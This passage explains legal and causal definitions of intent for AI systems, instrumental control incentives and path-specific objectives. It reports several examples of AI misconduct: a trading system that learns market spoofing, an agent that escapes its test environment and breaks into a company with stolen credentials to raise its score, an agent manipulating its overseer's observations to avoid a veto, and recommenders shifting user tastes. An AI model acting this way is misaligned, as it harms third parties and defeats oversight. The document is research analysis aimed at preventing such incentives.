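The causal definitions can describe this offence, but it takes two comparisons. The first is between placing the large order and not placing it. Coscia placed it to move the price. He did not intend to cancel it in this comparison, because guaranteeing a cancellation would have given him no reason to stay out of the market. The second is between cancelling the order after placing it and leaving it there. He did intend to cancel in this comparison, because a guaranteed cancellation would have made leaving the order just as good. An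 honest trader who withdraws an order when the market turns against her also intends to cancel it in the second comparison, but she differs from Coscia in the first because she places the order to trade. The appeals court drew much the same line between his orders and those that traders want filled under some conditions.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American constitutional law also separates purpose from foresight. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a verbal test that Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that a challenger must show a discriminatory purpose, and that a racially unequal effect alone does not make a law or official practice unconstitutional.

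In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court held that a legislature has a discriminatory purpose only if it acted at least in part "because of", not merely "in spite of", the harm to a particular group. Massachusetts gave veterans an absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. The legislature almost certainly foresaw the effect on women, but the Court upheld the law. The more inevitable the harm, the stronger the evidence that the legislature wanted it, but the Court did not treat inevitability as proof.

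This is close to asking whether the legislature would still have passed the law if it had made no difference to women. But the words "at least in part" are a problem for the causal definitions. Suppose a legislator values helping veterans at 10, excluding women at 2, and the law's drawbacks at −3. Passing it is worth 9. If help for veterans were guaranteed without the law, not passing it would be worth 10, so that guarantee alone would be enough to make the legislator not pass it. By these definitions, the legislator does not intend to exclude women, although doing so was part of the law's appeal. If the drawbacks were only −1, passing the law would be worth 11, and only guaranteeing both effects would be enough. The legislator would then intend both. A court applying *Feeney* would presumably want the same answer in both cases.

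### Bribing a mayor to expose corruption

A good motive does not stop a person from intending the means. In *R v Smith* (1960), a man offered a mayor a bribe and said he did so to expose corruption. The court held that he still intended to corrupt a public official, which was a crime. His plan would work only if the mayor took the bribe. If the mayor had been certain to take one anyway, the man could have exposed him without offering one. So the bribery was a means to the exposure rather than a side effect, and both causal definitions count it as intended.

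A person can intend a means without wanting it for its own sake. An assassin may dislike having to break into a house, but still intends to do so. The pain of a tooth extraction is a side effect rather than a means, because it contributes nothing to the patient's relief. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* classifies it as obliquely intended.

### Seven requirements for a definition

Ashton drew on this law to list requirements for a definition of intent for algorithms. The preprint of *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* had twelve. The published version kept seven, which Ward and colleagues list in an appendix. The five dropped requirements include that the agent was free to choose another action and that it actually acted rather than only imagining doing so. The table assesses both causal definitions against the remaining seven.

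| Requirement | 2018 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Partly | Yes, with an exception |
| The result need not be likely | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's own beliefs settle what is foreseeable | Yes | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes | Yes, with an added rule |
| Necessary means to an intended result are intended | Yes | Yes |
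| Near-certain side effects can be obliquely intended | No | No |
| Intending a future result takes a commitment to act | Not addressed | Only for a fixed policy |

Ward and colleagues conclude that their definition meets every requirement except the one on side effects, since it covers only direct intent. They also say that the 2018 definitions fall short, but argue this in detail only for the first requirement. The example of the recommender with the sleeping user supports that argument, but the example of the clerk who orders a printer shows that Ward and colleagues' definition can also count an outcome as intended when the agent could not have changed it.

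The second requirement is meant to stop people from escaping punishment because their attempt was unlikely to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Both definitions count this as intent, because even a small chance of success can be his reason for firing.

The law on attempts illustrates the third. In *Taaffe* (1984), a man had smuggled cannabis into Britain, believing that it was currency and that importing currency was illegal. Importing currency was legal, and the courts judged him on the facts as he believed them to be, so he was not guilty. The definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues can both be applied in the same way, using the facts as the agent believes them to be.

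The 2024 definition meets the fourth requirement only if we add the rule proposed earlier for failed attempts, which is to consider every setting the agent thought possible.

Commitment is harder to assess. A policy may commit the agent to its future decisions, but it is a long list of conditional plans, and courts have disagreed about whether such plans amount to intent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill the drivers, because he would have shot them only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, though other courts have accepted similar ones for other crimes.

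*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* concludes from the English law on attempts that if a company deploys a system whose policy includes a crime in some rare situation, the system is arguably attempting that crime from the first day. This seems too strong, because the 1981 Act also requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and switching on a system that might one day encounter that situation would often not meet this requirement.

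### A formal definition of oblique intent

Neither causal definition covers side effects, so Ashton added a definition that does. Suppose an agent performs an action $a$ with the direct intention of bringing about $\hat{O} = \hat{o}$. Let $O^*$ be some other variable, and let $C$ be a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends $O^* = o^*$ if at least one of these holds:

$$P(O^*_a = o^*) > C \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(O^*_a = o^* \mid \hat{O}_a = \hat{o}) > C.$$

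As before, the subscript denotes the value the variable would have if the agent performed $a$. The first inequality covers a side effect that is almost certain once the agent acts, and the second covers one that is almost certain if the agent gets what it wants. Neither inequality includes the agent's utilities, but they are still needed to show that the agent directly intended something.

The second inequality matters when a plan is likely to fail. Ashton gives the plane owner a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. With the earlier utilities, bombing would be worth 0.015 × (100 − 50) = 0.75 and shopping would be worth 1, so a rational owner would go shopping. The case therefore needs a bigger payout to make bombing the rational choice. With a payout of 200, for example, bombing is worth 0.015 × (200 − 50) = 2.25.

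| Held as bombing would make it | Value of shopping |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The payout | 0.015 × 200 + 1 = 4 |
| The deaths | 0.015 × (−50) + 1 = 0.25 |

If the payout were guaranteed, shopping would be the better choice, so the owner directly intends the payout and not the deaths. The probability that the passengers die is 0.015, far below any plausible threshold, so the first inequality fails. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, which kills everyone on board, so the probability of the deaths given the payout is 1. The second inequality therefore holds whatever the threshold, and the owner obliquely intends the deaths.

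The legal tests give different results for this owner. The *Woollin* direction requires death to be a virtual certainty as a result of the defendant's actions, and with this bomb it is not. He also falls outside the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge, since he is not practically certain that his conduct will kill anyone. (If people died, a prosecutor could still argue for murder on the ground of extreme indifference to human life.) The Law Commission's 1993 draft does cover him, because it applies to a person who knows that a result would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in causing some other result. Ashton's second inequality expresses this test in probabilities.

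The Law Commission's version seems better, because the deaths should not change from intended to merely risked when the owner buys a cheaper detonator.

The inequalities are flawed because neither requires the action to cause the side effect. For example, the plane model could include a variable for whether the insurer is solvent. An insolvent insurer pays nothing, so solvency is certain given the payout. The formal definition then implies that the owner obliquely intends the insurer to be solvent. The first inequality also holds if the insurer was almost certain to be solvent anyway. The informal definition in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* avoids this problem by requiring that the action, or the action together with the intended result, cause the side effect. The formal version needs the same condition.

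### The father and the burning house

The lawyer J. C. Smith thought a definition of oblique intent should also protect people who are trying to prevent harm. He imagined a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but that the child will otherwise die in the fire. Smith proposed that people do not obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it.

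Ashton's formal definition partly follows this, since it applies only to variables the agent does not directly intend to affect. The father acts so that the child will live. Under the definition, he does not obliquely intend the child's death even if the fall is likely to be fatal, because life and death are two values of the same variable.

The father does, however, obliquely intend the injury if it has its own variable and the fall makes it almost certain. Smith's proposal does not clearly help him, because he is trying to avoid the child's death and accepts the injury in order to do so. In English law, if the child died from the fall, an intention to cause serious injury would be enough for murder.

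One could instead use a variable for whether the child suffers serious harm of any kind. If a causal condition were added to the definition, the father would then not obliquely intend serious harm, because the child suffers it whether or not he throws the child. But it would be odd for the father's guilt to depend on whether the model has a variable for "injury from the fall" or for "serious harm".

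The Court of Appeal dealt with a comparable problem in *Re A* (2000), in which doctors wanted to separate conjoined twins. Both would die within months without surgery, which would probably save the stronger twin but would certainly kill the weaker. Two of the three judges accepted that the surgeons would intend to kill the weaker twin in the *Woollin* sense, but all three held that the operation would be lawful. Similarly, the father foresaw the injury, and perhaps even intended it obliquely, but he was right to throw the child. A definition of intent does not have to determine whether he was right.

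### Whose intent counts when an AI system acts

When people use a program as a tool, courts can look to their intent. Coscia wanted his orders cancelled, and the program carried out his plan. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether a contract between two trading programs was void for mistake. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's program had sold at about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set that price nine months earlier, for use when market data was missing. The programs were deterministic, so the court asked what the programmer knew and intended when writing the code. It found no proof that he had expected other traders to accept the price only by mistake, or had designed the program to exploit such mistakes.

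This approach fails when a system learns its own behaviour. Suppose a bank trains a trading system only to maximise profit, and the system learns to place large orders and cancel them. Nobody at the bank planned or expected this. The bank cannot be an accessory either, because an accessory needs someone else's crime, and an AI system is not a legal person that can commit one. Spoofing is also hard to identify without asking what the orders were for. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* gives this problem as the main reason to define intent for machines. A definition would make it possible to tell whether the system's conduct matched the offence, but would not settle who should answer for it.

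*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes a stronger case for ascribing intent. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been simply a report of what goes on in someone's mind. Courts routinely infer it from conduct or attribute it. Companies have no minds, but juries convict them of crimes that require intent. In contract law, a person who offers to sell a farm as a joke may have to sell it if the offer looked serious. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without supposing that the system is conscious or making it a legal person. Its human principals, not the system, would bear the consequences.

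They contrast this with a 2024 view from Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks for people. If that is right, the law can hold developers and users to a standard of reasonable care without establishing what a system intended. The advantage is that nobody has to settle which causal model a neural network uses, or whether a test of its behaviour changed more than one thing. This approach works well for negligence and product liability, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the bank's system was spoofing or trading honestly and cancelling often.

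Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, opposes ascribing any intent to the system. He argues that humans choose every machine learning system's objective, training data, deployment and prompts, and how closely to monitor it afterwards. He would trace a harmful output back through these choices and grade each person's fault as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. A manufacturer who puts the same number on every face of a die intends that number to come up, while the manufacturer of a fair die intends only the range of possible results, but may be reckless or negligent about a harmful one.

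One of Hilbert's examples raises a problem for his account. Operators had switched off an AI agent's safety filters to measure its raw hacking ability. The agent escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, in order to raise its score. If that was its reason, the break-in was a means and so intended under the causal definitions. The operators intended only the test. Hilbert replies that whoever sets a goal bears more responsibility when the means to it are harmful, and he quotes Anscombe's remark that people intend "the means you take to your chosen end". But it was the agent that took these means, and the operators may not have known that it would. They may have been reckless, which could be enough for a civil claim, but an offence of intentionally gaining access to a computer requires more.

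The discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday* depended partly on that difference. Derek Mobley argued that Workday's screening software had unlawfully rejected him for jobs. In 2024, a federal judge let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent and that its tools had a discriminatory effect. The judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because being aware of the effect was not the same as having the purpose of causing it.

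Scale also complicates the grading of developers. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. Over a million independent conversations, the probability of at least one harm is above 99.99%. Under Ashton's first inequality, the developer obliquely intends that someone is harmed if the action is releasing the chatbot, but not if the action is starting a single conversation. By the same reasoning, the builder of a long tunnel would obliquely intend a worker's death. Courts usually ask whether the risk in such cases was reasonable, which suggests that the definition should apply to harms in particular situations, not to the total over a product's lifetime.

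Finding intent in the system is compatible with tracing fault among people. If the bank's engineers test their system and find that it is spoofing, placing orders only to move prices and then cancelling them, the bank knows how it makes its money. If it keeps the system running for that profit, spoofing has become the bank's own means, and the bank is in much the same position as the man who bribed the mayor. It had no such intention before the tests. A bank might therefore prefer not to test, but courts have sometimes treated wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

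## Which variables an optimal agent has reason to control

The bank that tests its trading system for spoofing learns what the system is doing only after building it. It would help to know beforehand which parts of the world the system's objective will give it reason to influence. Everitt and colleagues address this with the instrumental control incentive, a property of a variable in a structural causal influence model. Whether a variable has this property depends on the optimal policies, so one can check for it without knowing which policy a particular system has learned.

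Roughly, there is such an incentive over a variable if expected utility would change were that variable to take the value it would have had under another action. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, given what the agent observes, $o$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_a} \mid o\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid o\right]$$

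for some alternative action $a$. The right side is the ordinary expected utility of the optimal policy. The left side is its expected utility in a hybrid world, where the agent still acts as $\pi^*$ prescribes but $X$ takes the value that $a$ would have given it.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

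### A recommender that can change tastes

Suppose a recommender can show either matching posts or nudging posts. Matching posts suit the user's present tastes, earn 1 click and leave those tastes unchanged. Nudging posts earn no clicks directly, but they shift the user's tastes in a way that earns 3 clicks later. The table includes the two hybrid worlds, and its last column shows the reward if the designers compute it from a frozen record of the user's original tastes.

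| Posts shown | Tastes | Actual clicks | Reward from the frozen record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Nudging | Shifted | 3 | 0 |
| Nudging | Held as matching would leave them | 0 | 0 |
| Matching | Held as nudging would make them | 4 | 1 |

If the reward is actual clicks, nudging is optimal. Nudging would be worth 0 instead of 3 if the user's tastes were held as matching posts would have left them, so there is an instrumental control incentive on tastes. With the frozen record, matching is optimal and is worth 1 whatever happens to the user's tastes, so there is no longer such an incentive.

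Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign of this kind, in which a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts the clicks. The recommender still has an incentive to increase the predicted clicks, and so to find posts the user would like. But the model has to represent the user's original preferences. If the designers train it on people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, the training data reintroduces the effect they wanted to exclude. One remedy is to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one offered. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats the frozen record as one of a larger family of training objectives that remove such incentives.

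The definition covers only variables that the agent can affect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had used a broader notion, under which an agent has an incentive to control any variable it would gain from setting directly. By that test, a recommender has an incentive to control the tastes the user had before it showed anything, and a man watering his lawn has an incentive to control the weather, although neither can affect them.

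### Reading incentives from the graph

Designers often know which variables affect which without knowing the equations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph of these effects is enough to rule out some incentives. They say that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if at least one model with that graph has that incentive. A graph with a single decision admits one exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to a utility through that variable. In the click-maximising recommender, the path runs from posts to tastes to clicks. The frozen record removes the arrow from tastes to reward, and no other path to reward passes through tastes, so the graph no longer admits an instrumental control incentive on tastes.

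Half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, $X$ has the same value under every action, so holding it at its value under $a$ changes nothing. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ cannot change the utility.

For the other half, we need a model with the incentive for any graph that contains such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best action is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have under action 0, the variables after it would copy that value and the utility would be 0.

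By the theorem, then, the incentive exists in at least one model with the graph, but it may not exist in the designers' own model. Suppose a shift in tastes is equally likely to gain or lose the recommender 3 clicks. The path from posts through tastes to clicks remains, but shifting tastes doesn't change the expected number of clicks, so there is no incentive.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. If the first digit is set to 9, there is an incentive to control the second. If the first digit is already set to 8, there is no such incentive, because changing the second digit can't open the lock. The graph is the same in both cases. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits one. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

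Ruling incentives out is still useful. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, and uses the criterion to compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning. Under ordinary training, the agent can have an incentive to control any later state or reward, because a path leads through each of them to a reward the agent is trained to maximize. Under the new method, an action still affects later states, but no path runs through them to the rewards for that action.

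The criterion is only as reliable as the causal graph it is applied to, and the same system can be modelled with different graphs. Carey discusses a learning system that estimates the long-run reward of each available action and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to its reward, so it can have an incentive to control that state. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate itself, and its effect on the next state is a side effect. Both models describe the same system, and any harm it does to that state may be just as closely adapted to earning reward when the model classes it as a side effect.

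A path also doesn't show what kind of influence to expect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent whose human overseer watches its conduct and can veto its plans. The agent might avoid a veto by behaving well or by manipulating what the overseer sees. In both cases, the influence runs through the overseer's observations to the agent's utility. The criterion therefore permits an incentive over those observations whether or not the agent deserves the overseer's trust.

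### How incentives differ from intentions

Ward and colleagues prove that the same graphical criterion applies to their definition of intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to a utility, and for every graph with such a path, there is some model in which the agent has that intention. Designers can therefore rule out both the incentive and the intention by removing all such paths through the variable.

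Within a particular model, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable without intending to affect it. Intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an incentive depends on what optimal policies would gain or lose through the variable, with losses counting as much as gains. In the plane bomber example, bombing is worth 50 to the owner, but it would be worth 100 if the passengers' fate were what it would have been had he gone shopping. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on their deaths, though he does not intend them. He has reason to want control over whether they die, and he would use it to save them.

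Everitt and colleagues say that their definition ignores side effects, and this is true of side effects that don't affect the agent's utility. A side effect that the agent dislikes does affect its utility, so an incentive to control a variable is not always an incentive to bring about the value the variable ends up with.

The incentive gives a better answer than the definitions of intent for the student who wants good grades and a job. Studying is worth 19 to her, but it would be worth only 9 if it did not change her chance of getting the job. She therefore has an incentive to control whether she gets the job, even though neither causal definition counts it as intended. Likewise, the legislator who values helping veterans at 10 and excluding women at 2 has an incentive to control the exclusion, because it adds 2 to the value of the law. This seems closer to acting "at least in part" because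 of the exclusion.

Intention can also occur without an incentive, because the incentive requires the inequality to hold for every optimal policy. Suppose matching posts earn 3 clicks whatever the user's tastes. Nudging posts and irrelevant posts earn 3 clicks only if tastes have shifted, and only nudging posts shift them. Matching and nudging are equally good. A recommender that shows matching posts gets the same clicks whatever the user's tastes, so there is no instrumental control incentive on tastes. But a recommender that has learned to nudge, when it could have shown irrelevant posts, intends to shift the user's tastes, because irrelevant posts would do just as well if the shift were guaranteed. Designers who checked this graph for a path would have seen the risk, so checking for a path is safer than checking for the incentive in a single model.

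Carey defines a notion that lies between the two, called subtractive intent. Carey calls the earlier notions additive intent, because their definitions add a guaranteed outcome to the rejected policy. An agent has subtractive intent to influence a variable if, without that influence, its chosen policy would be no better than the rejected one. The recommender that nudges for 3 clicks meets this test, because without the shift in tastes it would get 0 clicks, fewer than the 1 it would get from matching. The plane's owner does not meet it for the deaths, because bombing would be more attractive without them. Carey proves that the same graphical criterion also applies to subtractive intent.

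### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Removing an agent's incentive to control a variable doesn't stop the agent from influencing it. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) argues that the influence may even be the kind the designers wanted to prevent. In the paper's example, a system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and is rewarded for what the players then spend. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy one. To remove the incentive to distort players' rankings of the weapons, the designers instead reward the system for the purchases it would predict from each player's original rankings.

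This works if the choice is between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the second distorts the rankings. After the original rankings are restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases.

In a variant of the example, an equally flashy mace replaces the sword. Losing to a mace distorts the player's rankings, but it also teaches the player how to use one.

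| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's rankings | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Accurate | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Favour the mace | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Accurate | Never observed |

The new reward depends on the case in the third row, which never occurs. The system's data fit equally well with the theory that rankings determine what players buy and the theory that players buy the weapon they have learned to use. If the system adopts the second theory, it predicts that showing the mace will sell it whatever the rankings are, so it behaves exactly as it did before the redesign.

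More varied data might not help. The third row might occur only with unusual players, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that the method is generally unreliable when the protected variable and some other variable have mutual information, meaning each helps to predict the other.

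The theorem still holds despite this objection. Once the graph includes players' knowledge, a path runs from the choice of opponent through that knowledge to the predicted purchases, so the criterion permits an incentive to control that knowledge. Anything that teaches players about maces also distorts their rankings, so the designers protected one variable but left the system able to influence a proxy for it.

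A co-author of the original proposal agreed that an agent may still influence a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive on it. The word "instrumental" had been added to the name "control incentive" for this reason. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than the reply suggested, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

The reply describes a simpler problem, which arises even when the system predicts everything correctly. Suppose the recommender with the frozen record can also show sensational posts, which earn 2 clicks from users with their original tastes and shift those tastes as a side effect. It will show them to everyone, because 2 is more than 1. Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such cases. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy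 would leave it. Such an incentive is possible whenever the variable and a utility are both downstream of the decision in the graph, even if no path connects them.

Another commenter defended the frozen record as a partial remedy. Suppose a site suggests five posts one at a time, and a user leaves after ignoring one. Users click on a suggested cat post half the time. They click on the first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do then click on every later panda post. Five panda posts earn an average of 2 clicks and five cat posts about 0.97, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas and changes people's opinions of them. If the system instead calculates clicks from users' original opinions, its estimate for the five panda posts is only about 0.66, so it shows cats.

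For the game, the same commenter suggested computing the reward from players' original knowledge as well as their original rankings. Designers could do the same for every other possible proxy, but each variable they freeze also makes the system worse at increasing sales. The commenter noted that if this is acceptable, choosing opponents at random would be easier.

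## Path-specific objectives: rewarding only some routes of influence

If a recommender's reward is calculated from a frozen record of users' tastes, changing those tastes cannot increase its reward. Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea. The designers first decide which parts of the environment the agent should not use as a means. They then train the agent using only the influence that reaches the reward without passing through those parts.

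Path-specific objectives are meant to protect delicate state, meaning the parts of the environment that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its recommender should encourage, and a recommender that set out to change beliefs could do a lot of damage. Everything else is robust state, which the agent may use freely. Deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

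Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why it may be hard to specify a reward for a state:

1. There may be no right ranking of its possible values, or it may be unethical to write one down. Political views are like this.
2. There may be a right ranking that nobody trusts the designers to describe.
3. The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. An agent that can rewrite the program that computes its reward can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
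4. The law may forbid the reward. A firm that rewards its trading system for moving a share price may be manipulating the market.
5. The designers may want to keep roles separate. For example, a second agent may rely on a measure of the first agent's performance, which is a reason not to reward the first agent for the measure. Judges work under a similar rule when they have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

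It isn't enough to leave the delicate state out of the reward, as the recommender rewarded only for clicks shows.

Other researchers have tried to train agents not to change certain parts of their environment. A path-specific objective instead gives the agent no reward for changing them. Suppose a user is about to read a book that will change their tastes. A recommender rewarded for keeping tastes constant has a reason to distract the user from the book. A recommender penalised only for its own influence has no such reason, but it will give up clicks to avoid showing a post that would shift the user's tastes. A path-specific recommender does neither, because it shows whatever would get the most clicks if tastes took their default course, whether or not those posts change them.

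### Effects along chosen paths

The method depends on the path-specific effect, which is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen routes in the causal graph. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, explains the idea with a case that philosophers have debated since the 1970s. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose that in some group of women the pill causes three cases per 10,000 through the chemical and prevents three by preventing pregnancies. The pill then has no overall effect on thrombosis in that group, but it would only raise the risk for a woman who could not become pregnant anyway.

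To isolate one route, we can hold the other fixed in two ways. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) describes a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. If we fix the aspirin at a chosen dose whether or not the patient gets the drug, the drug works. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect. If we instead hold the aspirin at what the patient would have taken without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing. This is the natural direct effect, and it matters in practice because if the manufacturer found a way to stop the headaches, this patient would take no aspirin and would no longer recover.

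Path-specific objectives use the natural version because the designers want to know how well an action would do if the delicate state developed as it otherwise would have, rather than being set to a value they picked.

Effects along separate routes need not add up to the total effect. Suppose aspirin alone does not help this patient either. Then the drug has no effect directly and none through aspirin, yet the patient recovers when given the drug.

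Pearl defines the effect along any selection of arrows. In terms of an agent's action, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model with the default action and record the value of every variable.
2. Choose which arrows to keep and cut the rest.
3. Run the model again with the new action and the same background terms. Each equation reads the new values along the arrows we kept and the recorded values along the arrows we cut.
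4. Subtract the outcome of the first run from the outcome of the second.

Pearl illustrates this with an action $X$ that affects $Z$ and W. $Z$ also affects $W$, and both $Z$ and $W$ affect the outcome $Y$. We want only the effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, so we cut $X \to W$ and $Z \to Y$. The table shows the result for simple equations.

| Variable | Equation | Default, $X = 0$ | $X = 1$, all arrows | $X = 1$, chosen route only |
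|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | $X$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $W$ | $Z + 2X$ | 0 | 3 | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| $Y$ | $W + 10Z$ | 0 | 13 | 1 + 10 × 0 = 1 |

The total effect is 13, of which 1 comes through the chosen route. In the last column, $Z$ is set to 1 in the equation for $W$ and to 0 in the equation for $Y$. An ordinary intervention on $Z$ can't do this, because it gives $Z$ a single value that is used in every later equation.

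### The objective

A path-specific objective scores an action by its path-specific effect on total reward, compared with a default action. To compute it, designers must choose which arrows to keep, which action is the default, and what policy to assume for the agent's later decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues protect the delicate state by cutting every arrow into it from the agent's present or later actions. They also cut the arrows into it from the robust state, because the agent could otherwise influence the delicate state through the robust one. They keep the arrows that lead out of the delicate state, since the rest of the world still depends on it.

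With these cuts, the delicate state follows the course it would have taken under the default action. Its first value after the decision depends on earlier values, which the agent can no longer change, and on the action, which the equation sets to the default, so this first value is the default one. Its second value depends on the first and on the recorded default values of everything else, so it is also the default one. The same argument applies at every later step.

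Every other variable follows its usual equation. If $\bar{a}$ is the default action and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ is the course of the delicate state under it, the score of an action $a$ in a given context is therefore

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}} - \mathcal{U}_{\bar{a}}.$$

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The designers can therefore simulate each action, replace the delicate state with its default course, and add up the rewards.

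Once the delicate state follows the same course under every action, the agent cannot gain or lose anything through it. The graph for which the agent is optimal has no path from its action to the delicate state, so it admits no instrumental control incentive on that state. By the theorem of Ward and colleagues, which uses the same graphical criterion, the graph also rules out an intention to cause outcomes of the delicate state. These conclusions concern the modified model, and in the real environment the agent's actions still affect the delicate state.

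### Pushing someone into the river

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes so long that the reward is only 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path, and trying that way achieves nothing while they are there. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short way.

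An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route, for a return of 10. Under the definitions of intent, it intends the person to be in the river, because if the person were guaranteed to be there anyway, the agent could earn the same 10 without pushing anyone.

The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, with staying on the path as the default. It evaluates its options as if the person were still there even after a push, so the short way is worth nothing and the agent takes the long way.

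The table gives the returns from the paper. "Desired return" subtracts 11 for pushing the person. In this simple example the designers could have used that penalty from the start, but the method is meant for cases where they could not write one down.

| Agent | Behaviour | Actual return | Return with the delicate state held at its default | Desired return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
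| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way unless the person is in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, which is worth 10 because the objective now holds the person's position at its new value. It would do the same if the person slipped. Going the long way after an accident would not undo it, and would lower the desired return from −11 + 10 = −1 to −11 + 1 = −10. The agent can therefore respond to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

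For this to work, the designers have to update the assumed position at each decision. If they fixed it permanently on the path, the agent would go the long way even when the short way was open.

If there is no penalty for delay in the example, pushing the person and then taking the long way also scores 1, because the objective still assumes that the person is on the path. The agent is then indifferent between pushing first and taking the long way at once. If it did push, it would next take the short way, just like the ordinary agent. Any small penalty for delay makes it strictly better to take the long way at once.

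The designers also have to protect the right variable. The agent needs the person out of the way, not hurt, so it would still have pushed if the designers had marked only the person's injuries as delicate. Quinn addressed this problem in moral philosophy by asking what must happen to the victim for the plan to work, rather than whether the plan requires the harm.

### Estimating the default course

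The designers need to estimate how the delicate state would develop without the agent's choice. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

| Method | Assumed course of the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | What would happen if a trusted policy took over now | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
| Rule for the state | What a separate forecast predicts from the current state | They know how the state usually changes |
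| Frozen state | It stays as it is now | They can record the state and expect little change |

Suppose a user of a video site is learning to cook and would move from simple recipes to harder ones over the next few months, whatever the site showed. With a frozen state, the objective would score next month's videos as if the user were still a beginner. A rule for the state could assume that the user progresses as learners typically do. With a baseline policy of picking videos at random, the site could simulate this user's progress, taking into account what the user has already watched. The paper describes the baseline policy as the most principled of these methods and the others as approximations to it.

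Each of them requires the designers to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when that state consists of someone's beliefs. The estimate also must not depend on anything that the present action affects. If it followed the real consequences of the agent's actions, the result would be the ordinary training objective, with the same incentive.

A poor estimate that meets this condition does not restore the incentive, but it can make the agent behave foolishly. If the default action in the ice cream example were to push the person, the objective would score actions as if the short way were about to open. The agent might then pass up the long way and wait for an opening that never comes. The choice of default action therefore needs a justification, as does the choice of reference set in the definitions of intent.

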